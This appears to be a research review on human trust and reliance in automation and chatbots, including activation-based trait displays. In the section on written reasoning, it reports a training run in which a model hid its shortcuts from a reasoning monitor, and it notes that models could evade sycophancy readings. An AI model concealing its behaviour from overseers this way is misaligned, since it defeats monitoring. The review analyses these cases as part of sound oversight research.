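How closely reliance follows trust also depends on whether people think they are working with a machine. In the experiments reported in *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000), operators of a simulated plant could hand over control of a pump. Some handed it to an automatic controller and others to what they believed was a human colleague, although the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust dropped quickly in both cases when performance declined, but it was less closely related to delegation when operators thought their partner was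 human. One possible reason is that operators feel fully responsible for what a machine does but share responsibility with a colleague. If users treat a chatbot partly as a colleague, a warning could lower their trust without making them rely on it much less.

### Failures that busy people miss

A failure can lower an operator's trust only if she notices it. Lee and See describe flight simulations in which people who monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks were poor at detecting its failures, whereas people with no other tasks detected almost all of them. The result did not change when the participants were experienced pilots and the failures were rarer. Giving people 10 minutes of manual control in the middle of the session substantially improved their detection of later failures.

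High trust in automation doesn't always make people inattentive. In one experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest that people who are inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine does. But the difference appeared in a single condition, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

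These results matter for displays because users have to watch a display too. Much like the pilot with several tasks, someone reading a long reply about a medical test may not look at a meter beside the text.

### Displays of confidence and limits

A pilot needs to know more than an aid's overall reliability to decide whether to follow its advice in a particular case. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a display meant to solve this problem. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator, with an automated aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its ability to do the task, along with the recent trend.

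The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite recoveries, so a pilot who acts on a wrong diagnosis has to reverse that response quickly.

Of the displays tested on older automation, this one is the best precedent for an activation display. It gave performance information, a forecast of how well the aid would do in the case at hand, and it changed pilots' behaviour as well as their beliefs. The change was also selective, since pilots became better at reversing the responses that were failing, and a general rise or fall in trust would not easily explain that. But the result depended on a confidence value that was informative about whether the aid was right, and on pilots being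 able to see soon afterwards how the aircraft responded.

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front, but its braking is limited and its sensors can fail. In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2007) designed a display that continuously showed the gap to the car ahead in seconds, the time to a collision at current speeds, and how fast the distance was changing. The researchers made the system exceed its braking limits in heavy traffic and made its sensors fail in rain.

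A driver using this display can watch the situation approach the braking limit and take over before the car reaches it, while an alarm that sounds when the system fails leaves much less time. In *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, Seppelt (2009) writes that such displays give purpose, process and performance information together, because they show how the current situation affects what the automation can do. Seppelt concludes that they are a viable way to calibrate both trust and reliance.

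In a later paper, *Keeping the driver in the loop*, Seppelt and Lee (2019) report that continuous feedback on how close the automation is to its limits can get people to respond proactively, if the display doesn't demand too much attention. This changes their reliance, and the change is selective if drivers take over near the limits and leave the system on elsewhere.

### Explaining errors in advance

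Results are less encouraging for information that doesn't change from case to case. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* studied an automated target recognition system and found that people who learned its false alarm rate trusted it more, but trust did not differ between systems with low and high rates. Equal trust was defensible because the researchers had kept overall accuracy the same, but it is worrying that disclosure raised trust whichever rate people learned.

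Dzindolet and colleagues had found a stronger effect of this kind in 2003. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one, unless they had learned why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, including when neither was warranted. Process information can therefore reduce disuse and increase misuse at the same time, and a test that measures only whether reliance rises would count both as success.

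Advance information can also keep trust steady after a failure. In one driving-simulator experiment, 47 people rode in an automated car, and for about half of them it malfunctioned once, slowing down and stopping by itself at the roadside. Some of them had heard beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and had been through such a stop in practice. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows:

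| | Before the malfunction | Just after | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not prepared (11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Prepared (12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The dip was statistically significant only in the group without preparation. But the groups were small, and a significant dip in only one group is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between groups. The preparation also combined an explanation with first-hand experience, so either could have been responsible. The experiment did not measure reliance, and it is unclear whether the steadier trust was more appropriate. A large loss of trust would have been an overreaction to one mild malfunction that the car handled safely, but the same preparation might do harm if it kept trust high while the car was getting worse.

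In a related experiment with 31 people, trust also fell when an automated car reached a planned limit and asked the driver to take over, even though the automation was working as designed. Trust recovered during the next stretch of automated driving. A chatbot might similarly lose some trust when it correctly tells a user to see a doctor.

Teaching people when to use a system has had more selective effects. In another driving study, some drivers learned from an in-car tutor when the automation was safe to use, while others read a brochure. Compared with the brochure group, drivers with the tutor used the automation correctly more often in the first session and relied on it inappropriately less often throughout, but they showed some undertrust in the last session.

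### Whether a warning is worth acting on

People sometimes seem to ignore the quality of warnings altogether. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2014), Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton had 60 students track a moving box with the mouse, as if operating a drill, while a tone signalled when a cart in a hidden window was ready. Each of four groups had a different version of the alert system, and all four versions were equally good at telling ready carts from unready ones. At one extreme, the system detected 91% of ready carts but also sounded for 15% of unready ones. At the other, it detected 67% and sounded falsely for 3%.

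The students responded to about 97% of alerts, and the rate did not differ significantly between versions. This was sensible given the rewards, although it looks like blind compliance. Drilling earned 3 minerals a second, and a ready cart was worth 100. If checking the cart took five seconds, a student gave up 15 minerals, so an alert was worth following even if it was right only one time in six. Zuniga and colleagues think the students took no notice of the error rates because they lost little by checking.

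How users respond to a chatbot warning will depend partly on what they have to do to heed it. If a high sycophancy reading only prompts the user to reread a paragraph, she can act on many false alarms without losing much time. The accuracy of the reading becomes important when heeding it means giving up an answer she needs within the hour.

Designers also have to decide when to show a warning. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada note that most research has focused on keeping systems continuously transparent, and little has examined how to detect when a person trusts a system too much or too little. They propose detecting this from the person's behaviour. In later work, they found that giving people a cue at such moments improved calibration compared with giving no cue. Similarly, Srinivasan and Thomason found that explanations supporting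 an AI's answer helped most when shown only at moments of low trust. However, software can tell that a driver is relying on a failing system only if it can measure the failure, which is much harder when a chatbot gives advice about a marriage.

### How far the results extend to chatbots

Some of these findings should carry over to chatbots because they concern human attention and learning. Users' trust is likely to lag behind drift in a chatbot's reliability, busy users will miss signs of that drift, and an explanation may raise trust whether or not the chatbot is reliable. The cockpit display's success is less likely to carry over because it depended on conditions that most conversations lack.

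The pilots all wanted to avoid a stall, which is easy to recognise. A chat user, by contrast, may want accurate advice and comfort at once, or want one at the start of a conversation and the other at the end. The same empathy reading could then be welcome at turn three and a warning sign at turn ten.

The pilots could also see when a response had failed, and their reversals depended on seeing this. When a chatbot gives in to a false claim, the user sees a polite reply that agrees with her. She is more like the people in the colour experiments, who never learned the right answers. An activation display would therefore have to provide evidence that the pilots got from the aircraft. Users would also find it harder to discover that the display was wrong, since they would have nothing to compare it with.

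Operators in most of these studies could take over the work by hand. Chat users can turn to a search engine, a friend or a fresh conversation, but people often ask a chatbot because they don't know how to find the answer themselves. In a study of a navigation aid that Lee and See mention, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Similarly, a user who doesn't know how to answer a legal question herself may keep following a chatbot after a warning.

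Chatbots also differ from pumps in that their behaviour depends on what the user does next. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message strongly predicts how far a model is from its assistant character, so someone who sees a warning can ask for a blunter answer and may get one. The older experiments mostly tested whether people would keep using the machine or take over, so they offer little guidance on whether a display would help people correct a chatbot.

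Another advantage of the cruise-control display was that engineers can work out how hard the system can brake, so the display can show drivers how close they are to a limit with a known meaning. A sycophancy score has no comparable limit, since nobody knows at what value a chatbot's advice becomes worse than the user's own judgement.

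## Whether other displays improve reliance on language models

Researchers have tested several kinds of display with people who use language models. Some displays showed the model's reasoning or an explanation of its answer, which is process information in Lee and See's terms. Others showed the model's confidence (performance) or explained what a language model is and what it is for (purpose). Unlike McGuirl and Sarter's pilots, most participants in these experiments couldn't easily check whether the answers were right.

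### Measuring appropriate reliance

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when that is undesirable. Overreliance corresponds to misuse, and underreliance to disuse. A test of a display therefore has to record what people do with a chatbot's answers, separately for right and wrong answers.

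Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and users can't tell which ones. If they accept 70% of the answers regardless of whether they are right, they accept 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones. A new display then makes the chatbot look more careful, and users accept 80% of both the right and the wrong answers, or 56 right and 24 wrong. Users now rely on the chatbot more, but no more selectively, because 30% of the answers they accept are still wrong.

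A simple measure of selectivity is the difference between the two acceptance rates:

$$s = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

This measure is 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and 1 for someone who accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. The table adds a third invented case, in which a display helps users tell which answers are wrong.

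| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 49 (70%) | 21 (70%) | 58 | 0 |
| Persuasive display | 56 (80%) | 24 (80%) | 62 | 0 |
| Informative display | 56 (80%) | 15 (50%) | 71 | 0.3 |

A decision is correct when the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The persuasive display raises the number of correct decisions from 58 to 62 because users accept more answers and most of the answers are right. Users are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If only 40 of the 100 answers were right, the same rise in acceptance would lower the number of correct decisions from 46 to 44. Overall accuracy can therefore be misleading. Some experimenters avoid this problem by making the AI right exactly half the time, so that an equal rise in acceptance of right and wrong answers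 leaves the total unchanged.

Acceptance is also an imperfect sign of reliance, because people who already know an answer will accept it without relying on the chatbot. Experimenters deal with this by choosing questions that participants can't answer, or by asking for their own answers first. A harder problem is that many questions have no agreed answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance is difficult to detect when people ask a chatbot about life choices or ethical judgements. These are among the subjects where a sycophancy reading would be most useful, but most of the experiments use exam problems and factual questions.

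### Visible reasoning and explanations

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether a model's reasoning trace helps people judge answers they can't check themselves. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person saw eight problems, four of which the model had answered correctly, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group of 25 people saw only the answers, and four other groups of 25 each also saw a different kind of explanation.

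| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help. Their figures don't support the first claim. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than the answer-only group and about the same share of wrong ones, so they were about as selective as the group with two-sided arguments. The study's main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest in the answer-only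 group, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% in the full-trace group.

However, each row of the table is based on only about 200 judgements, so the differences between groups could be due to chance. The experiment therefore does not show that traces mislead people or that two-sided arguments work better. But people in every group accepted around half of the wrong answers.

Participants also rated whether each trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. When they found the trace helpful, they judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were right. When they found it unhelpful, they judged the answer correct only 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were right. Finding a trace helpful was therefore weak evidence that the answer was correct, and finding it unhelpful was more useful as a warning. Similarly, an activation display that shows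 nothing worrying may reassure users more than it should.

A much larger experiment found that summaries of reasoning did not improve scores. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test, with help from a chatbot that was right on five of them. People who saw only GPT-5's answers solved 6.18 problems on average. Those who also saw a summary of its reasoning solved 6.11, although they trusted the chatbot more (3.83 compared with 3.61 on a five-point scale) and spent 16 minutes longer on the study. The similar scores could mean that people who saw summaries accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, or that they used the chatbot just as the others did.

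A third group saw a full reasoning trace and solved only 5.46 problems. But this trace came from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and participants had to press a button to see the final answer, so the length of the trace may not explain the low score. People in all three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that users mistake the ease and pleasure of reading an explanation for their own understanding.

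In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. This is probably because an explanation gives users more text from the same model, whereas a source gives them something to check the answer against, and an inconsistency is a warning they can see for themselves.

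But people don't always act on evidence they could check. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that breaks a model's answers about research papers into claims and matches each to evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. A study this small could miss a modest change, and several participants did little editing because they were short of time. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a display by trust ratings alone.

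### When the reasoning is flawed

Showing users a model's reasoning can help them catch its mistakes only if they notice flaws in the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people a picture and short description of a social situation, along with a model's moral verdict and chain of reasoning. Some chains were sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants flagged an error in 69.0% of the chains with contradictions, 66.3% of those with invented details and only 39.4% of those with missing steps, as well as in 15.5% of the sound chains. The researchers also examined reasoning that six models had produced on their own and found that missing steps were the most common flaw, so users may most often encounter the type of error they are worst at catching.

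People judged the reasoning partly by its conclusion. When the reasoning was sound and the verdict matched the benchmark's label, only 4% flagged an error, but 27% did so when the verdict was wrong. Agreement with the verdict, on a scale from 1 to 7, also depended on both:

| Reasoning | Agreement with right verdicts | Agreement with wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Missing step | 5.15 | 2.81 |
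| Contradiction | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Invented detail | 4.68 | 2.07 |

The flaws mostly reduced agreement with the model where it was right. A contradiction lowered agreement with right verdicts by 1.24 points but with wrong ones by only 0.09, perhaps because agreement with wrong verdicts was already low and had less room to fall. Participants could judge these scenarios by their own moral sense, which people can't do when they ask about an unfamiliar medicine. Park and colleagues showed everyone some reasoning, so we can't tell from their results whether people would have judged better without it.

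*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drawback. The researchers asked 68 people whether they accepted a model's answers to six factual questions. Participants accepted 94% of the answers that came with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. In one example, the model says correctly that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but its reasoning begins by placing the city in California. A user who rejects this answer has noticed a real error but made the wrong decision. Activation displays could cause disuse in the same way if users see that a chatbot is flattering them and reject an answer that is right.

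### Better presentation

People may prefer a way of presenting a model's reasoning without evaluating the model's work any better. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 participants. In some formats, the model set out a plan before carrying it out or divided the problem into smaller ones. The researchers put a single error into some of the reasoning and asked participants to find it. Participants preferred the formats with plans and subproblems, but were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. In the formats they preferred, they also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often, and sometimes reported high trust along with little willingness to check. Similarly, *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that people found redesigned explanations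 of mathematical problems more useful and easier to use, but judged the answers no more accurately.

A more ambitious approach lets users edit the model's reasoning. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, an interface that turns a model's reasoning into a tree of topics. Users can correct, delete or add branches before the model gives its final response, and Hippo asks them for missing context. In a study with 16 people, participants reported more control over the reasoning, more awareness of its assumptions and more confidence in their decisions with Hippo than with a simpler editor.

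Hippo addresses a weakness of most displays, which give users a reason to worry but no way to fix the problem. But Pang and colleagues used decisions with no single correct answer and relied on people's accounts of their experience. A merely persuasive interface could also make people more confident, so the study can't show whether they relied on the model more appropriately.

### Expressed confidence

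People rely more on an answer when the model sounds sure of it. Sun and colleagues showed participants a model's reasoning and ended some of it with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Participants accepted 96% of answers after a confident sentence, 91% without either kind of sentence and 84% after a doubtful one. Every participant saw each kind of sentence with both correct and flawed reasoning, so the sentence carried no information about quality. Like the persuasive display in the worked example, it only changed how willing people were to accept answers.

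Confident wording can also make people less critical without changing how much they say they agree. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, participants flagged errors in 40.5% of chains with confident wording and 47.0% of those with neutral wording. Their agreement and trust barely changed, so measuring agreement alone would have missed the effect.

In an experiment with 404 people answering medical questions, expressions of doubt such as "I'm not sure, but..." made participants less confident in an AI search engine and less likely to agree with it, and their answers became more accurate. This result alone doesn't prove that participants became more selective about when to agree, because agreeing less often in general also raises accuracy when a system is wrong often enough.

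According to Palod and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that showing an AI's confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not the accuracy of their decisions. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 80% confidence and eight of them are right. A user who gives each answer an 80% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, but she can't tell from the score which two are wrong. If she puts her own chance of being right at 65%, she will follow all ten. A score changes her decisions only when it raises her trust above 65% or lowers it below.

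In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that users overestimate a model's accuracy when they see its default explanations. An accurate confidence display could reduce this error, but models are often overconfident when they state their confidence in words.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares displays of a model's uncertainty at different levels of detail. Marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at detecting its errors. Showing uncertainty for the relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, and they said they relied more on the AI and its uncertainty information. The display seems to have partly replaced the checks it should have prompted. A chatbot user might similarly see a low sycophancy reading and decide that she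 doesn't need to ask anyone else.

### Messages about what a language model is

Information about purpose is the hardest kind to test, because a message about what a model is for usually also includes some information about how it works. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos of about five minutes each for *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, which comes closest to Lee and See's idea of purpose. The third presented them as companions with their own intentions.

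In the first study, 470 people watched one of the videos or none and then answered questions about language models. The companion video led people to attribute more mental capacities to the models (an average of 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 in the other groups). But people who watched it trusted the models' output less than those who watched the tool video (4.31 compared with 4.77). A user can therefore think of a chatbot as more like a person without expecting it to be more accurate.

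The second study, with 604 people, also measured reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right, and half of its explanations contradicted themselves. A contradictory explanation was as likely to accompany a right answer as a wrong one. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on answers with contradictory explanations.

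Chen and colleagues suggest that such a message could help people stay vigilant. But in this experiment, contradictory answers were right as often as they were wrong, so rejecting them wouldn't have made people more selective. Vigilance may be more useful in ordinary life, where a contradictory explanation is probably a sign that the answer is wrong. The message that had this effect was also about how models work, so the result is only weak evidence about purpose in the strict sense.

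*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports that explaining how language models work did not significantly change people's trust in them for health information, though there was a hint of a small effect. Compared with a generic disclaimer, messages about the risks generally made people less comfortable relying on a model instead of an ordinary search, by an amount that varied with the task. Participants rated their comfort and did not have to act on right or wrong answers.

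A message shown before the conversation also stays the same when the chatbot changes. It might lower trust at every turn, or prepare users for drift in general, but users can't learn from it that the reply at turn 12 is worse than the one at turn 3. Improving temporal specificity requires information that changes with the conversation.

### Reliance over a whole conversation

Most of these experiments present one answer at a time, and few measure reliance over several turns. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a useful example of how to measure this in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They had 77 people use a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank items by their importance for survival, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers inserted plausible false statements into the chatbot's replies. Participants could check these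 against common sense in the first task, the article in the second and the web in the third.

A browser extension recorded participants' clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers measured overreliance by how much the false statements influenced participants' submitted work, then grouped sequences of actions to see which were associated with overreliance. People who relied less on the false statements read the task carefully at the start and edited text after pasting it. Those who relied on them more tended to copy whole sections and return often to the chatbot's replies.

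Some people hesitated over a false statement, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted the statement anyway. This is a particular problem for warnings about drift, because a user who sees a high sycophancy reading may ask the chatbot whether it's just being nice, and a sycophantic chatbot could easily reassure her. So a test of an activation display should record whether people notice a warning and what they do next.

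The method would need some changes to test whether other displays improve reliance. Liu and colleagues counted only false statements, so a participant who rejected everything the chatbot wrote would get a perfect score. Adding true but surprising statements would show whether a display also makes people reject true statements. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made it hard to finish without it, which probably increased reliance. To study drift, they would have to make the chatbot less reliable partway through the conversation and count how many turns people took to adjust their reliance.

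Logs of ordinary conversations can't replace such experiments. As *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, logs record what users write next but mostly don't show what they believe or later decide. For example, a log may show that a user asked for a source but not whether she then took the medicine.

### When written reasoning leaves something out

Even a reader who checks every step of a model's written reasoning may learn little if the text doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Several experiments have found that a model's reasoning text can omit factors that affected the answer. Many users don't see the original text anyway, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show summaries of it, according to Palod and colleagues.

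Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes in its reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the model only by its written reasoning would have overestimated its improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

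Written reasoning can still be informative. In the SPINE tests, many reasoning traces contained the right answer even though the model gave in to the user in its reply. But how much a trace reveals depends partly on how the developer trained the model, which users can't see.

Readings from activations seem to avoid this weakness because they don't depend on the model's own account of what it is doing. A model can leave a factor out of its written reasoning, but any factor that affects the answer has to pass through the activations, from which the model computes each token.

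This reply assumes that the display picks out the relevant part of the activations. The information may be among thousands of numbers without showing up in a score for sycophancy or empathy. The reply also assumes that the score tracks the behaviour rather than just words that often go with it. For example, a sycophancy score that rises with compliments could stay low when a chatbot agrees with a false claim without complimenting the user.

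Finally, the reply holds only if nobody trains the model to produce better readings. If users dislike high sycophancy scores, a developer might penalise them during training. The model could then become less sycophantic, or it could start to represent sycophancy in a way the display no longer detects. The user would see the same drop in scores in either case.

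## How activation readings are made and tested

A sycophancy score can help a user only if it rises when the chatbot is about to give in and stays low otherwise. That depends on how researchers find a direction for sycophancy in the model's activations and what they check the score against. Karny and colleagues describe these steps for their 2026 display, which runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model.

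### Building a trait vector

The researchers built one trait vector for each of six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. They first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five pairs of opposite system prompts per trait. For empathy, one prompt tells the model to respond with deep understanding and compassion, and its opposite tells it to be detached and keep to the facts. Claude also wrote 40 questions likely to bring out each trait, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost a job. Llama answered every question under all ten prompts, giving 400 responses per trait.

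A model doesn't always do what its system prompt asks. So another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged how strongly each response expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept responses to the positive prompts only if they scored 50 or more, and responses to the negative prompts only if they scored 50 or less. They also discarded refusals. For each remaining response they averaged the activations over all its tokens. They then averaged the results within each group and subtracted one group from the other:

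$$v = \bar{a}_{+} - \bar{a}_{-}$$

The subject matter should largely cancel out, because both groups answer the same questions. The vector $v$ keeps whatever tends to differ between, say, flattering and honest responses, including any wording habits that accompany flattery.

The first vectors for toxicity and sycophancy did badly in later tests because Llama had refused many of the requests and the judge had misclassified some of the subtler responses. The researchers then generated five responses for each combination of prompt and question and switched to a stronger judge, GPT-4.1, which fixed the problem. The sycophancy score therefore depends a good deal on which responses one language model labels as sycophantic.

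This method follows the persona vectors that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) describes persona vectors as directions built from plain-language descriptions of traits. Building them this way takes little work because nobody has to label examples by hand.

### From a vector to a score

When the user sends a message, the software takes the activation $a$ at the message's last token and computes how far it points along $v$:

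$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

The dot product $a \cdot v$ multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results, and $\|v\|^2$ is the squared length of $v$. In two dimensions, for example, if $v = (3, 4)$ and $a = (3, 1)$, then $a \cdot v = 9 + 4 = 13$ and $\|v\|^2 = 9 + 16 = 25$, so the score is $13/25 = 0.52$. The score is a forecast because the model hasn't yet written its reply.

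Dividing by the squared length sets the score's unit so that the two group averages, whose difference is $v$, always score exactly 1 apart. But a score of zero has no similar meaning. Suppose the sycophantic responses average $(5, 5)$ and the honest ones $(2, 1)$, which again gives $v = (3, 4)$. The sycophantic average then scores 1.4 and the honest average 0.4. The activation $(3, 1)$ scores 0.52, close to the honest average, but the display would still label it sycophantic because it labels all positive scores sycophantic and all negative ones honest.

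Zero lies midway between the two groups only if their averages have the same length, and the published formula does not correct for this. A change in the score from one turn to the next is therefore easier to interpret than whether the score is positive or negative.

The raw scores also have different ranges for different traits, so the researchers rescaled them. They had Claude write system prompts that push each trait to its extremes. They then simulated 12-turn conversations, with the user messages in ten random orders, and recorded the highest and lowest scores. The software divides a positive score by the highest value and a negative score by the lowest, and shows anything beyond these limits as 100%. For example, if the highest simulated sycophancy score were 0.65, a score of 0.52 would appear as 80% sycophantic.

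The 80% figure means 80% of the most extreme value in one set of simulated conversations, though a user could easily mistake it for an 80% chance that the reply will flatter her. Readings of 80% on toxicity and 80% on sophistication are alike only in that each is high for its own trait.

### Trained probes

Researchers can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how to weight the activations to separate two categories. A probe can learn to ignore directions that vary for unrelated reasons, whereas a trait vector is only a difference between averages. However, a probe needs more data and can pick up accidental patterns in it.

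Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes in TalkTuner, which displays what the activations of the chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B reveal about its user. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with simulated users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probes on the activation at its last token. They held back a fifth of the conversations for testing. On these, the best probes were right about age 98% of the time, gender 94%, education 96% and socioeconomic status 97%.

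With 19 real users, the probes' accuracy across age, gender and education averaged 78% after six turns. A display that always showed "adult", "college" and "female" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees and at least 17 were adults under 35. High accuracy on synthetic conversations is therefore a poor predictor of how well a display will perform with ordinary users.

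Probe readings can change quickly. In a small project, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, the researcher trained probes to read a user's age group from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, then gave the model conversations in which a user of a different age took over partway through. The reading switched at once if the new user announced the change, and otherwise took up to two turns on average. When asked for the user's age group, the model mostly answered "child" whoever was writing, so its activations contained information that was missing from its answers. A language model wrote the conversations, 48 of each kind, so the speed may not carry over to real chats.

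### Whether the directions affect behaviour

A direction can correlate with a trait without helping to produce it. Researchers test for a causal role by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of $v$ to its activations while it writes, and checking whether its behaviour changes.

Zeng and colleagues steered two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, along vectors for 53 traits and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 100. Sycophancy, hallucination and hyperbole rose the most. Empathy in a clinician's role hardly changed, because both models already expressed it strongly. The study therefore provides better causal evidence for sycophancy than for empathy.

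The study also shows that safety training can make it harder to produce a vector for a harmful trait. Gpt-oss-20b refused to write "evil" responses, so the standard method had nothing to average, and the researchers had to use a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model. Designers may have the same trouble with other harmful traits, the ones a warning display most needs to cover.

Steering does not seem to depend much on who writes the contrasting prompts. In *PERSONA* (2026), vectors built from a very small model's prompts gave LLaMA-3-8B an average score of 8.93 on a personality benchmark, compared with 8.39 when the researchers told the model which personality to adopt.

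TalkTuner's probes also passed a causal test. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. Chen and colleagues also trained a second set of probes on the user's last message, without the added sentence. These steered the model more successfully (93% to 100% of test questions, compared with 80% to 93%) but were slightly less accurate at reading the user's attributes. The best direction for changing the chatbot's behaviour may therefore differ from the best one for reading those attributes.

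Steering shows that artificially pushing activations along $v$ produces the trait, but not that a chatbot that becomes sycophantic in an ordinary conversation does so by moving along $v$. A reading can also be right about the information in the activations and still predict the reply poorly. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested this with 1,200 dialogues in which a piece of information changed partway through. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B recovered the current value 89.7% of the time. When the model wrongly answered with the old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 82%.

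### What the validation measured

To validate their trait scores, Karny and colleagues had Claude write system prompts that express each trait at levels from 1 to 10, with ten prompts per level. They combined each prompt with 20 questions, computed the scores and tested how closely the scores followed a straight line when plotted against the requested levels. The fit was close for all six traits, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.90.

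The same team got weaker results a year earlier on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, with 25 prompts per trait. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) reports an $R^2$ of 0.73 to 0.90 for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination. The team suggests that hallucination is hard to elicit consistently, so the responses behind its vector were less representative. The 2026 display omits hallucination. It also uses a larger model and a better judge for sycophancy, so it's unclear which change improved the sycophancy score.

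The 2026 team also checked whether Claude's prompts expressed the intended levels. Three people, one of them an author of the study, rated 60 of the prompts on the same ten-point scale, and their ratings differed from the requested level by 0.99 points on average. This supports using the prompts as a yardstick, but the raters saw only the system prompts, and nobody rated the chatbot's replies.

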